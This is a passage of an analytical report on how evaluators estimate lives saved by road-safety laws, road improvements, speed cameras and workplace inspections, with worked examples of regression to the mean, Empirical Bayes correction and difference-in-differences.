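The reviewers also traced the assumed effects to an earlier Bloomberg evaluation, which assumed that a drink-driving law cuts road deaths by 4.5 per cent on average. That figure came from American research, and a newer review of laws in low- and middle-income countries implied about 3.5 per cent. For a speeding law in Kenya, the earlier evaluation assumed a cut of 12 per cent in the first year, 8 per cent in the second and 2 per cent in every later year. But the studies behind those figures had found that the effect disappeared within a few months or about two years.

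In the end, Rethink Priorities reduced the estimated effectiveness of the Chinese and Vietnamese laws by 40 to 80 per cent. (A table in its report gives the new values as 40 to 80 per cent of the old ones, a cut of 20 to 60 per cent.) The change from 4.5 to 3.5 per cent would justify a cut of only about 22 per cent. The rest reflects the reviewers' judgement of what the death records could support, not a new measurement of the laws' effect.

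### When the laws would have passed anyway

A law can save many lives even if the campaign for it saved none, because the government may have been about to pass it anyway. In the helmet example, a campaign that brought the law forward by four years would deserve credit for 480 lives instead of 1,200.

Open Philanthropy had earlier credited Bloomberg with 75 per cent of the laws' benefits for ten years. Rethink Priorities replaced both numbers with a single estimate of how many years of benefit the philanthropic work had added, either by getting a law passed sooner or by improving it. It chose 0.4 years for China and 3.8 for Vietnam.

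China got the lower figure because its government was already acting against drink-driving. It ran a large enforcement campaign in 2009, before Bloomberg's programme there began, and tightened the rules again in 2010. WHO, the programme's main partner in China, may have helped improve the 2011 law, but the reviewers could not establish this. In Vietnam, by contrast, the AIP Foundation and its partners brought ministries together to discuss a helmet law, helped the government plan its enforcement, and ran a publicity campaign. Vietnam's earlier helmet rule, which applied only outside towns, had largely failed.

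With all these changes, the estimate for the two countries fell to 11,958 lives, compared with 70,414 in Open Philanthropy's earlier estimate and 159,607 in the Bloomberg evaluation. The lower estimate still comes from a model, and the 0.4 and 3.8 years are judgements from case studies. Rethink Priorities contacted 20 experts but was unable to interview anyone directly involved in the legal changes.

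Despite the smaller total, it concluded that this kind of advocacy was cost-effective enough for Open Philanthropy to consider, even after allowing for campaigns that fail. It estimated that philanthropists had spent only about $6 million on advocacy in the two countries.

### The iRAP estimate

The International Road Assessment Programme (iRAP) rates roads from one to five stars for safety and recommends improvements such as barriers and crossings. In *STOP THE PRESS! 700,000 deaths and serious injuries saved* (2024), iRAP announced that road changes made using its method had prevented almost 700,000 deaths and serious injuries in 74 countries since 2016. The number comes from *Statistical estimation of fatal and serious injuries saved by iRAP protocols* (Li, Bradford and Bachani, 2024). Li and Bachani work at Johns Hopkins University, and Bradford works at iRAP.

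The paper describes its design as a before-and-after study, but it compares two modelled estimates rather than counts of casualties. Surveyors film a road and record its features, and iRAP's model converts these into an expected number of deaths and serious injuries. After the improvements, surveyors can film the road again and put the new features through the same model, though for some projects the second estimate was based on the planned design instead of the finished road. The paper counts the difference between the two estimates as the number of casualties prevented. A new barrier therefore reduces casualties in this calculation by the amount the model assumes, regardless of how many people are killed or injured on the road.

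Li and colleagues had both estimates for at most 99 of their 1,039 projects, and those were all in India, Mexico or El Salvador. For 22 projects in India, the estimated saving was 33,797 deaths and serious injuries a year on 16,054 kilometres of road, or 2.11 per kilometre. They apply that rate to 35 other Indian projects and use results from the three countries to estimate savings in the other 71 countries. The rates are per kilometre surveyed, although Li and colleagues say that local agencies vary widely in how many of the recommended improvements they make.

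The extension to other countries is also hard to follow. According to the paper, the estimates use an average saving per kilometre, but the national totals imply savings of 1.67 per kilometre per year in Pakistan and 0.03 in Australia. The paper does not explain the difference.

The yearly savings from 2016 to 2024 add up to 699,768. The paper appeared in April 2024, so that total included most of a year that had not yet happened. Assuming improvements last 20 years raises the total to 3.2 million by 2044. Li and colleagues acknowledge "massive extrapolation" and warn that the choice of roads was not random, which could bias the results. They also think the total may be too low, because they left out more than two-thirds of the roads that iRAP had rated.

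iRAP's chief executive nevertheless called the impact "real and measurable". The announcement does include some observed changes, such as a 54 per cent fall in deaths on 62 kilometres of highway in Karnataka, India. Those results do not confirm the worldwide total, and a simple comparison with earlier years is a weak baseline for a road that engineers chose because it was dangerous.

### Seat belts in the United States

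The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, starts its seat belt calculation from deaths that did happen. The method in NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Restraint Use in Potentially Fatal Crashes* (1995) takes the number of people who died while wearing a belt and works out how many belted people must have been in crashes that would otherwise have killed them. If D belted people died and belts prevent a proportion e of such deaths, then:

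lives saved = D / (1 − e) − D

Suppose 10,000 belted car occupants died in a year and belts cut the risk of death by 45 per cent. Then 10,000 / 0.55, or 18,182 people, would have died without belts, so belts saved 8,182 of them. The result is sensitive to the assumed reduction in risk, and would be 6,667 at 40 per cent and 10,000 at 50 per cent.

Both inputs depend on knowing who wore a belt. Since revising its method in 2002, NHTSA has used police reports of belt use for each person killed, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics. Police records of survivors are less reliable. If people who escaped with minor injuries falsely say they were belted, belts look more protective than they are. NHTSA therefore used a correction factor in its long-standing estimates of belt effectiveness, which are 45 per cent for car drivers and 60 per cent for drivers of light trucks and vans.

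The baseline in this calculation is that nobody in those crashes wore a belt. This is reasonable for judging belts as equipment, but it does not show the effect of a seat belt law, since many people would have worn belts without one. NHTSA has also estimated the lives saved by vehicle safety technologies in general from 1960 to 2012. That total includes equipment that manufacturers installed before regulations required it, and some that was never required, so it does not measure the effect of regulation.

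### The case for modelling

Official counts of deaths can be badly wrong, and a model may be the only way to correct them. Brazil's death register recorded 31,945 road deaths in 2019, but the country's compulsory motor insurance scheme paid 40,721 claims for road deaths that year. Bhalla, Job and colleagues (2023) investigated the gap in *Assessing discrepancies in estimates of road traffic deaths in Brazil* and found that doctors had assigned many deaths to vague causes, such as an unspecified event. They redistributed these deaths among the specific causes, in proportion to the deaths already recorded under each for people of the same age and sex, and allowed for deaths missing from the register. Their estimate of road deaths in 2019 was 31 per cent above the official figure.

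The official trend was much more accurate than the official total. Registered road deaths fell by 27 per cent between 2012 and 2018, and Bhalla and colleagues put the fall at 25 per cent after their corrections. If a register misses the same share of deaths every year, the percentage change will be correct, but the number of lives saved calculated from it will be too low.

The Global Burden of Disease study, a much more elaborate model, did worse on the trend, showing a decline of only about 10 per cent, because its final estimates did not closely follow the register data behind them. *Estimates of mortality from external causes in Brazil, 2010-2019* reports similar smoothing for other violent and accidental deaths. For example, the global model showed a stable homicide rate where the register showed a fall of almost 20 per cent. This weakens one of the checks on Vietnam's helmet law, since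 a model that smooths its data could miss a sudden fall in deaths.

Modelling also has an advantage when the true effect is small. In a country with 1,000 road deaths a year, a law that cuts deaths by 4 per cent saves 40 lives. Chance alone gives the change from one year to the next a standard deviation of about 45 deaths, so comparing the year before the law with the year after could easily show no benefit. If good studies in similar countries have found a 4 per cent effect, they are better evidence than that comparison. This argument for modelling is weaker for China, where road deaths number in the hundreds of thousands and chance variation is tiny compared with the disagreements between sources and the effects of other changes in transport.

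Before a government adopts a measure, a model is often the only way to estimate its effect. Regulators face this when they project the benefits of a workplace rule. *Estimated potential death and disability averted with vehicle safety interventions* calculates what south-east Asian countries could gain if most road users had selected safety equipment, and tests how much the results change under different assumptions. Once a measure is in place, evaluators can begin to replace those assumptions with observations. Li and colleagues recommend that road agencies collect records of crashes, injuries and deaths wherever possible, to measure the effect directly and to correct the model for places without such records.

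## Regression to the mean and the speed camera figures

Crash records can also mislead when a road authority has used them to decide where to act. Sites treated after a bad run of crashes tend to improve anyway, through regression to the mean. British researchers argued for more than a decade about how much of the improvement at speed cameras this explains.

### Why the worst sites improve

In a county with 1,000 equally dangerous junctions that average four crashes each over three years, chance alone will give some junctions many more. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, about 51 junctions will have eight or more crashes, with an average of 8.7. After the council puts up warning signs at all of these junctions, their average should fall to about four over the next three years, a drop of 54 per cent, even if the signs have no effect.

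Maher (2015), in *If we want safer roads, we need higher standards in casualty data*, gives an example from golf. The ten leading players after two rounds of the Open have usually been skilful and lucky. In the last two rounds they take about four more strokes per round, because only the skill lasts. Similarly, injury rates tend to improve at firms that inspectors target for their bad records, and an AI model tends to do better when developers rerun only the test prompts it failed.

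### The Empirical Bayes correction

Real junctions are not equally dangerous. One with ten crashes may have been unlucky, or it may have a blind bend, and often both are true. To separate luck from danger, an analyst needs a reference population, meaning a set of similar sites that show what is normal for a site of that kind. The Empirical Bayes method then takes a weighted average of the normal count and the site's own count:

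expected count = w × reference mean + (1 − w) × observed count

w = 1 / (1 + reference mean / dispersion parameter)

The weight w comes from a simple model of how crash counts vary. Each site has its own long-run average, and its count in any period varies around that average by chance, following a Poisson distribution. The long-run averages also differ from site to site, following a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive numbers. Call the reference mean μ and the dispersion parameter K. The variance of the long-run averages is μ²/K, so a small K means that some sites are much more dangerous than others. Chance adds a variance of μ. The share of the total variance that comes from chance is therefore

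μ / (μ + μ²/K) = 1 / (1 + μ/K) = w

If a site's count is above the reference mean, on average a share w of the excess is bad luck and will not recur. Subtracting that part of the excess from the observed count gives the expected count.

Suppose a council installs a speed camera at a site where police recorded ten crashes in the previous three years. Similar sites average four, with a dispersion parameter of 2, so the empirical Bayes estimate gives a weight of one-third to that average and two-thirds to the site's own count. The expected count is therefore 4/3 + 20/3, or 8. Police then record six crashes in the three years after installation, which is 40 per cent below the recorded ten but 25 per cent below the expected eight. If crashes also declined by 10 per cent across the region, the expected count falls to 7.2 and the reduction to 17 per cent.

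The estimated reduction depends on which sites count as similar. If the council's engineers choose camera sites from roads that average seven crashes instead of four, w is 0.22 and the baseline is 8.4 after adjusting for the same general decline. The same police counts then give a reduction of 29 per cent.

Rare outcomes usually need larger corrections. For example, if similar sites average one serious crash and K is still 2, w is two-thirds, and a site that recorded four serious crashes has an expected count of two.

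Analysts can rarely find many near-identical roads, so they often predict the reference mean from a formula. Mountain, Hirst and Maher (2004), in *Costing lives or saving lives*, did this for 62 fixed cameras on British roads with a 30 mph limit. For ordinary A-roads without a central divide, their formula for injury crashes per year was

0.9 × q^0.6 × L × exp(0.08n / L)

where q is traffic in millions of vehicles a year, L is the length of road in kilometres and n is the number of minor junctions. K was 1.9. A one-kilometre stretch with 5 million vehicles a year and five minor junctions would have about 10.6 crashes in three years.

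That formula came from data for 1980 to 1991, and the risk of a crash had since fallen by about 2 per cent a year. For a camera installed in January 2001, Mountain and colleagues would multiply the prediction by 0.76, which reduces 10.6 crashes to about 8. Without this step, the baseline would be too high, and the estimate of the camera's effect would include improvements that had happened on all roads.

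After correction, the estimated effect of the cameras was a 25 per cent reduction in injury crashes within 500 metres, almost the same as the observed fall of 26 per cent. Fatal and serious crashes fell by 34 per cent, but regression to the mean accounted for 18 percentage points of that fall and the national trend for another 5. That left an estimated reduction of 11 per cent due to the cameras, with a 95 per cent interval from a 26 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase. About 5 points of each reduction came from drivers switching to routes without cameras, so part of the benefit may have been at the expense of other roads.

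### Britain's four-year evaluation

British police began using speed cameras in 1992. In 2000 the government let eight areas recover the cost of their cameras from fines, and it opened the scheme to the rest of the country the following year. Local partnerships of police forces, councils and courts chose the sites under national rules. By 2004 the guidelines for a new site required at least eight injury crashes per kilometre in the previous three years, including four fatal or serious ones.

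*The national safety camera programme*, by Gains, Nordstrom and colleagues, evaluated the first four years of the scheme for the Department for Transport in 2005. The study covered more than 4,000 sites in 38 areas. At most sites the baseline was the three years before the camera, adjusted for the trend on other roads in the area. By this measure, the number of people killed or seriously injured fell by 42 per cent, or 1,745 a year, and injury crashes fell by 22 per cent. Gains and colleagues acknowledged that these figures allowed for the trend but not for how partnerships had selected the sites. At many sites, the baseline years overlapped with the years whose crashes had qualified the site for a camera.

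Linda Mountain and Mike Maher tried to correct for selection in an appendix to the evaluation. They needed traffic and road data that the partnerships had not routinely supplied, and they obtained them for only 317 sites. Their formulas did not suit the 101 rural sites, so they corrected the results for the other 216, as Allsop recounts in his 2010 review.

| Camera and type of crash | Reduction after allowing for trend | Reduction after also allowing for regression to the mean |
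|---|---|---|
| Fixed, all injury crashes | 18.8% | 16.6% |
| Fixed, fatal and serious | 38.9% | 23.5% |
| Mobile, all injury crashes | 26.0% | 19.4% |
| Mobile, fatal and serious | 51.6% | 17.6% |

The correction for fatal and serious crashes implies that a temporary excess made up about 20 per cent of the baseline at fixed cameras and about 41 per cent at mobile ones.

These 216 sites do not represent the rest of the country well. Two-thirds of the 52 fixed cameras were in Staffordshire, where the main evaluation found 5 per cent more deaths and serious injuries than expected, compared with a 47 per cent reduction at fixed urban cameras nationally. More than a third of the 164 mobile sites were in South Wales. The corrected percentages are therefore better evidence of how much selection can matter than of what cameras achieved nationally.

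### The dispute over the reference population

Mountain and Maher used all classified roads with 30 or 40 mph limits in six counties as their reference population, and their formulas took account of traffic, length and minor junctions. In effect, they assumed that a camera site differed from other roads with the same traffic and layout only in its recent crash record.

Allsop thought this "hardly conceivable". Partnerships had to show that a site had a history of speed-related crashes and a certain level of speeding, and that other engineering measures would not work there. Police officers and engineers who knew the local roads then chose from a longer list of candidates. If they were good at spotting dangerous places, camera sites would have had more crashes than ordinary roads even in an average year. The reference mean would then be too low, the correction would remove too much, and the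 cameras would have prevented more crashes than Mountain and Maher estimated. The same thing happens in the earlier example when the reference mean changes from 4 to 7.

Mountain and Maher replied that speeding at the camera sites was not unusual for roads with those limits. Their study of 62 cameras offers some support, since 64 per cent of vehicles at those sites broke the limit before installation, compared with 59 per cent of cars on 30 mph roads nationally. However, this does not answer Allsop's point about local knowledge, because a road can be dangerous for reasons that traffic counts and speed surveys miss.

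Allsop's argument also has a weakness, because a site's history of speed-related crashes comes from the same few years of records as its crash total and so can also be partly bad luck. He acknowledged in 2004 that it was "a matter of speculation" whether the candidate sites had higher or lower averages than ordinary roads, although he could think of no reason why they would be lower. Long crash records for sites that engineers shortlisted and then rejected would have been a better test of his argument.

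### Checks without a reference population

A site's earlier history can also show whether its baseline was unusually bad. Six partnerships gave Allsop totals for the three years before the baseline period, and four of the six included deaths and serious injuries or the crashes that caused them. These rose from 757 in the earlier period to 910 in the baseline period. If they had followed the national decline of about 3.5 per cent a year, they would have fallen to about 681. The excess of 229 is about a quarter of the baseline count.

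Allsop also estimated the effect of cameras from changes in speed, which avoids the problem caused by selecting sites by their crash counts. A large body of research suggested that deaths and serious injuries varied at least with the cube of average speed. At fixed urban cameras, speeds fell by about 16 per cent, to 0.84 of their previous level. Since 0.84³ is 0.59, deaths and serious injuries should have fallen by 41 per cent. Allsop expected the true reductions to be larger than these predictions at most sites, because partnerships had chosen places where speed was causing crashes.

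The table shows the estimated reduction in people killed or seriously injured under each approach. The third column is based on Allsop's assumption, made only for illustration, that the correction for 216 sites applies to all urban cameras.

| Type of site | Trend only | Corrected using ordinary roads | Corrected using earlier years | Predicted from speeds | Allsop's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
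| Fixed urban | 47% | 30% | 29% | 41% | 35–40% |
| Fixed rural | 62% | none | 50% | 22% | 30–50% |
| Mobile urban | 35% | 10% | 13% | 10% | 15–30% |
| Mobile rural | 34% | none | 12% | 6% | 15–30% |

Allsop judged that, overall, cameras had prevented about 1,000 people a year from being killed or seriously injured, with a range of 800 to 1,300. That is well below the original 1,745 but may still be too high. For urban sites, the check against earlier years came close to the Mountain and Maher correction, which Allsop believed went too far, and his own ranges are higher than both. The evaluation's figures imply a baseline of about 4,150 people a year. Reducing that baseline by a quarter, as the earlier years suggest, would leave about 700 deaths and serious injuries prevented a year. Allsop noted that the six partnerships were not representative, so 700 is also a rough figure.

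The speed evidence later became less convincing. Allsop (2013), in *Guidance on Use of Speed Camera Transparency Data*, compared changes in speed with changes in injury crashes at 132 cameras and found no relationship. Chance variation at individual cameras could have hidden one, but the result does not support estimates based on speed alone.

### Leaving out the selection years

In 2011 the government told English councils to publish yearly crash figures for their fixed cameras, usually going back to 1990. With such long records, an analyst can simply leave out the years that influenced the choice of a site. This method divides a camera's history into four periods:

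1. the years before site selection
2. the selection period, when a bad record helped to qualify the site
3. any gap between selection and installation
4. the years with the camera

The baseline is the crash rate in periods 1 and 3, adjusted for changes across the wider area. Allsop preferred this to Empirical Bayes, which would have needed a suitable reference population and much more data.

Allsop's results for 24 cameras in Warwickshire show how much the selection years can affect the estimate. Relative to the rest of the county, fatal and serious crashes at these sites were 114 per cent higher in the assumed selection years than in other years before installation. After installation, they were 32 per cent lower than in those other years (95 per cent interval 3 to 54 per cent). Using the selection years as the baseline would have given an estimated reduction of 68 per cent.

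The published data do not show which years influenced the choice of camera sites. In the first edition of his guidance, in June 2013, Allsop assumed that they were the last three calendar years before installation. Maher commented on the analysis, and Allsop also looked more closely at recorded selection periods from several areas and at work by Dave Finney, an engineer from Slough who had used a similar method. Allsop concluded that partnerships typically took longer to install a camera than he had assumed, and changed the period to the first three of the last four years before installation.

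Forster (2013), in *DfT endorses new method to measure speed camera impacts*, reported the effect of this change across nine partnership areas. Allsop's estimate of the reduction in fatal and serious crashes fell from 27 to 22 per cent, and in all injury crashes from 15 to 14 per cent. He accepted that regression to the mean might still explain some of the reduction, but thought it could explain only a small part.

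Finney reached a much stronger conclusion. He studied mobile cameras in the Thames Valley and claimed to have proved "beyond reasonable doubt" that regression to the mean explained the whole fall in deaths and serious injuries. In a later study he found no evidence that the area's fixed cameras had reduced collisions either. The former operations manager for those cameras called the method badly flawed, according to Forster (2014), in *Are the safety benefits of fixed speed cameras real, or imaginary?*

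A real but modest benefit would be hard to detect in a single area. The speed data suggest that mobile cameras might cut deaths and serious injuries by only 6 to 10 per cent. If an analyst expects 200 such casualties without cameras, a 10 per cent cut means 20 fewer, but chance variation has a standard deviation of at least 14. Finding no benefit in such data is therefore weak evidence that the cameras did nothing.

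The Department for Transport's head of statistics called the framework both men used to handle regression to the mean "straightforward and logical", but he did not endorse either man's results. He also said a larger, peer-reviewed study would be valuable.

Maher warned that the four-period method exaggerates the benefit if some of the selection years remain in the baseline. When he applied it to London, he had to go back five years before installation instead of four. He then found no significant effect on either all injury crashes or serious ones. For the partnerships in Allsop's report, however, he estimated reductions of 15 per cent in injury crashes and 25 per cent in fatal and serious crashes, close to Allsop's figures.

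Other London studies had found benefits. Allsop describes one that compared 77 camera sites with untreated sites matched on crash history, traffic, length and location. Matching on crash history helps because the untreated sites should regress to the mean too. The study estimated that the cameras reduced injury crashes by 12 per cent and fatal and serious crashes by 21 per cent. An earlier evaluation covered all the main roads in part of West London, including stretches without cameras, so random highs and lows in crash numbers roughly cancelled out. It estimated that speed cameras reduced deaths and serious injuries by about 135 over three years, after subtracting increases on surrounding roads and the effect of red-light cameras.

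Public bodies have often reported camera results without correcting for trend or regression to the mean. Transport for London announced in 2014 that deaths and serious injuries had fallen by an average of 58 per cent at its camera sites, but Maher points out that they had fallen by the same percentage across the whole city. In his advice to Transport Scotland, he noted that yearly bulletins on more than 400 Scottish camera sites had made neither correction.

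### North Yorkshire

York and North Yorkshire Road Safety Partnership's *Road Safety Enforcement Reviews* (2025) contains a more favourable evaluation, which Newcastle University completed in April 2024. It examined 50 of the area's more than 800 mobile camera sites, those with plenty of data, and dropped one that had no recorded collisions. Casualties at the other 49 fell from 339 in the five years before the cameras to 209 in the five years after. The Newcastle team credited the cameras with about 120 of the 130 fewer casualties, a reduction of 36 per cent. (Its report puts the combined effect of regression and trend at 7 per cent, but the other ten casualties are only 3 per cent of 339.)

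The team used Empirical Bayes. Its records went back to 2000, so it could calculate the reference mean from the same sites in the years before the baseline period. This avoided the argument over whether ordinary roads are a fair comparison.

The allowance for trend may be too small. Casualties across the sites had been falling almost in a straight line since 2000, long before the first of these cameras was installed in 2013. Yet at Leeds Road, where casualties fell from 33 to 7, the team attributed only 0.35 of the drop to the trend and 1.07 to regression to the mean. The team also estimated the trend entirely from years before the baseline period and had no untreated sites to show what happened later. At some sites the years with cameras included the pandemic, when people drove less, and the analysis would attribute any resulting fall in casualties to the cameras.

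The same research group had found smaller effects elsewhere. At 56 mobile sites in Northumbria, correction reduced the fall in casualties from 32 per cent to 7 per cent. At 22 sites in an earlier North Yorkshire study, it reduced the fall from 28 per cent to 20 per cent. The York and North Yorkshire Road Safety Partnership document also cites Allsop's estimate of a 27 per cent fall in fatal and serious crashes, more than ten years after he replaced it with 22 per cent.

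### Judging a single camera

Allsop's guidance advises council officers against choosing which cameras to keep or remove by whether crashes fell or rose at each one. At one Warwickshire camera, police recorded 14 injury crashes in the 12 years before installation, excluding the selection years, and 4 in the 6 years after. The yearly rate fell by 43 per cent, or by about 26 per cent after allowing for the decline across the county. With only four crashes after installation, one or two more would have greatly changed the result.

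In North Yorkshire, the Newcastle team estimated that the cameras had increased casualties at 15 of the 49 sites, but the increase was statistically significant at only three. Even if the cameras had no effect anywhere, chance would produce about one significant increase among 49 sites. The three sites deserve a closer look, as the team recommended.

Newspapers have also published lists of the "worst" cameras, where serious crashes rose after installation. Mountain and colleagues point out that some of these sites may have had unusually few serious crashes beforehand, so the increase could be due to regression to the mean.

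### Evidence from other countries

Researchers abroad have found average effects similar to the corrected British estimates. According to the York and North Yorkshire Road Safety Partnership document, a 2016 review of 51 studies by Steinbach and colleagues found that camera programmes reduced injury crashes by 18 per cent and fatal or severe crashes by 21 per cent (95 per cent interval 13 to 29 per cent). These averages combine studies with very different baselines. According to the foreword to Allsop's 2010 report, an earlier review of 35 of the same studies concluded that their methods varied too much to establish the size of the effect.

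Individual studies that corrected for regression to the mean found different effects on the most serious crashes. At 223 fixed cameras in Norway, injury crashes fell by 22 per cent, but crashes that killed or severely injured someone did not change significantly. At 65 fixed cameras in Flanders, serious and fatal crashes fell by 29 per cent, while the 8 per cent fall in all injury crashes was not significant.

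The evidence indicates that speed cameras reduce injury crashes nearby by roughly 15 to 25 per cent on average, though their effect on fatal and serious crashes is less certain. It does not support using the original British figure, a 42 per cent fall in the number of people killed or seriously injured, as an estimate of their effect.

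## What workplace safety rules and inspections achieved

In 1971, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began setting safety rules for employers and sending inspectors to enforce them. Workplace deaths were already becoming rarer, and they have become much rarer since. Supporters often credit OSHA with a fall of about 60 per cent in these deaths, but its contribution depends on how far the death rate would have fallen without it.

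### Deaths at work before and after 1970

The economist John Leeth (2012), in *OSHA's Role in Promoting Occupational Safety and Health*, traces the workplace death rate back to 1933. The National Safety Council, a non-profit organisation, put it at 37 per 100,000 workers that year, 18 in 1970 and 8 in 1992, so it fell by 56 per cent between 1970 and 1992. The Bureau of Labor Statistics began a more reliable official count in 1992, and its figures show a further fall from 5 per 100,000 in 1993 to 3.6 in 2010.

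The two series are not continuous, so part of the 80 per cent fall from 18 in 1970 to 3.6 in 2010 comes from the change of source. Combining the percentage changes within each series gives a fall of about 68 per cent.

Between 1933 and 1970 the death rate fell by about half, or 1.9 per cent a year. (Leeth gives 2.2 per cent, but he spreads the fall over 33 years instead of 37.) If that decline had continued, the rate in 1992 would have been 11.7 instead of 8. On this projected baseline, the old trend accounts for about 6 of the 10 deaths per 100,000 that disappeared after 1970, which leaves about 4 for OSHA and everything else that changed. Even that may overstate OSHA's effect. According to Leeth, Butler (1994) found no effect of OSHA in the same data, with or without allowing for other influences on the death rate.

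One of those influences is a shift towards safer industries. Suppose that 40 per cent of a country's workers are in dangerous industries, where 30 in every 100,000 die each year, and the rest are in offices and shops, where 5 do. The overall rate is 15. If half of the workers in dangerous industries move to offices and shops, the overall rate falls to 10, although no job has become safer. In the United States, manufacturing, mining, logging and farming have all employed a shrinking share of workers. In 2010 the death rate there was 27.9 per 100,000 in farming, forestry, fishing and hunting, and 0.9 in finance.

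Leeth also doubts that inspectors could prevent many of the remaining deaths. In 2010, 40 per cent came from transport incidents and 18 per cent from assaults and other violence, which OSHA's rules hardly address. Self-employed people, whom OSHA does not cover, accounted for 22 per cent of deaths. But these shares describe the workplace after forty years of OSHA. If its rules had already prevented many falls and machine accidents, transport and violence would make up a larger share of the remaining deaths.

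Leeth concludes that OSHA was not the main cause of the decline. He gives more weight to better technology, the shift in employment and the money employers lose through accidents, since dangerous firms have to pay more for insurance and offer higher wages to attract workers. He wrote the paper for the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, but he thought it would be unwise to abolish OSHA or seriously reduce its role.

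A defender of OSHA could reply that a long decline does not continue by itself. Earlier interventions may have produced part of the fall before 1970. Massachusetts required guards on factory machinery in 1877, and by 1920 most states required employers to compensate injured workers regardless of fault. Once firms have taken the cheapest precautions, further progress may require new interventions.

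Coal mining offers some support for this view. *Regulations at Work* (Feldman, 2011), a chapter published by the advocacy group Public Citizen, reports that the death rate in coal mines barely changed between 1950 and 1969. Congress then passed a mine safety law, and the rate fell by half within four years. In manufacturing, injuries that kept people off work rose from about 12 per million hours in 1963 to 15.2 in 1970. But some of that rise came from a booming economy, in which factories hired inexperienced workers and ran at full capacity, so that part might have reversed without OSHA.

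If the death rate would have stayed at 18 without OSHA, the agency deserves credit for the whole fall in the rate. National totals can't show how long the decline that began before OSHA would have continued without it. Many economists have therefore compared individual firms or industries.

### Early studies of inspections

About half of the inspections by federal and state safety agencies follow a complaint or an accident. In his testimony to Congress, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine explains that comparing inspected firms with other firms can make inspections look harmful, because inspectors go where the problems are and the firms they inspect often have more injuries. He adds that comparing a firm with its own past can make inspections look effective because of regression to the mean. According to *OSHA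 Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), matching firms or adjusting for their differences can still give highly inaccurate results.

Cooke and Gautschi (1981) estimated that OSHA citations reduced the days lost to injury by 23 per cent at factories in Maine with more than 200 workers. But the factories that OSHA visited had considerably worse records than those it didn't visit, and Leeth suspects regression to the mean.

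Smith (1979) partly solved this problem by comparing plants inspected early in a year with plants inspected late in the same year. Inspectors presumably had similar reasons for visiting both groups, but the first had more time to fix hazards before the year ended. McCaffrey (1983) and Ruser and Smith (1991) applied the same method to later years. The method can detect only improvements that appear within months.

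Viscusi (1986) tested whether injuries fell in industries that received more inspections. Scholz and Gray (1990) estimated the effect of all enforcement on large, hazardous plants, including the threat of a visit. Their 1993 study followed plants for three years after the year of an inspection.

| Study | Period | Estimated effect on injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Smith, 1979 | 1973 and 1974 | Reduction from inspections in 1973, none in 1974 |
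| McCaffrey, 1983 | 1976–1978 | None |
| Viscusi, 1986 | 1973–1983 | Reduction of 1.5 to 3.6 per cent |
| Scholz and Gray, 1990 | 1979–1985 | Reduction of 10 to 16 per cent |
| Ruser and Smith, 1991 | 1979–1985 | None |
| Gray and Scholz, 1993 | 1979–1985 | Reduction of 22 per cent at plants that received a penalty |

Gray and Scholz's 22 per cent reduction applies only to plants that inspectors penalised, which were 9.3 per cent of their sample. Averaged over all the plants, the reduction is about 2 per cent, which is within Viscusi's range. Viscusi's earlier study, covering 1972 to 1975, found no significant effect, but Leeth says it may have had too few years of data to detect so small a change.

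The estimate of 10 to 16 per cent is harder to reconcile with the others. More than 90 per cent of the estimated reduction came from deterrence, meaning improvements at firms that inspectors had not yet visited. Smith objected in 1992 that so large a reduction would have been visible in national injury figures. Firms also had little reason to fear the penalties. At the end of the 1970s, a typical firm had less than a 1 per cent chance of being inspected in a given year. An inspection led to about two citations of at most $200 each, so the expected fine for breaking the rules was about $4 a year.

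### Random inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006, Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied these inspections in *Science*. Because the workplaces were chosen at random, a recent accident could not explain both the inspection and the later fall in injuries.

Levine and his colleagues compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar uninspected firms. They matched each inspected firm with one in the same industry and part of the state, choosing the closest in number of employees when several were available. All the firms had a single site and at least 10 employees. The researchers counted injuries from insurance claims instead of the firms' own injury logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which can make injuries appear to rise.

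The study used a method called difference-in-differences. It measures the change in each group and attributes only the difference between those changes to the intervention:

effect = (inspected after − inspected before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Suppose yearly injuries fell from 500 to 405 at the inspected firms and from 400 to 360 at the comparison firms. The counterfactual baseline for the inspected firms is 460, which is 500 minus the drop of 40 at the comparison firms. The inspected firms had 405 injuries, so the effect is 55 fewer injuries a year.

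The two groups started at different levels, so it may be more reasonable to assume that injuries would have fallen by the same percentage in both. The comparison firms improved by 10 per cent, which makes the baseline 450 and the effect ratio 405 / 450, or 0.90. A simple statistical model for many firms and years follows the same logic:

log(expected injuries) = firm effect + year effect + β × inspected

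The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, and the year effect accounts for changes that affect all firms, such as a recession. The variable "inspected" is 0 before a firm's inspection and 1 afterwards, and stays 0 for firms that are never inspected. If β is −0.1, the inspection reduced injuries by about 10 per cent.

This method requires that, without the inspections, injuries in both groups would have followed the same trend, even if the groups started with different injury rates. Analysts can test this indirectly by checking whether the trends matched before the inspections. The US Department of Labor's review of the study reports that they did, and that the groups also had similar injury records.

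Random inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injury claims by 26 per cent. The lower injury rates seemed to last for at least five years. The study found no significant harm to employment, payroll or sales, although the 95 per cent interval for sales is wide, from a fall of 8.4 per cent to a rise of 8.8 per cent. The claim of "no detectable job loss" is better supported, because the interval for employment runs from a fall of 0.5 per cent to a rise of 5.8 per cent.

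Levine described the study to Congress as a randomised controlled trial, but the Department of Labor rated its evidence of cause and effect as only "moderate". In a true trial, the comparison group is the firms that were in the draw but not selected. Levine and his colleagues did not know which firms had been in the draw, so they picked similar firms from all those without an inspection. Some of these may have been selected but never visited, because inspectors had some discretion. If inspectors tended to skip firms that were about to improve or get worse, the estimate would be biased. The result is still more convincing than those of the earlier studies, because chance played a large part in which firms were inspected.

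Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a later trial by the same three researchers. The trial tested a federal programme that aims inspections at workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. Random assignment is especially useful at such workplaces because regression to the mean should lower injuries equally in both groups.

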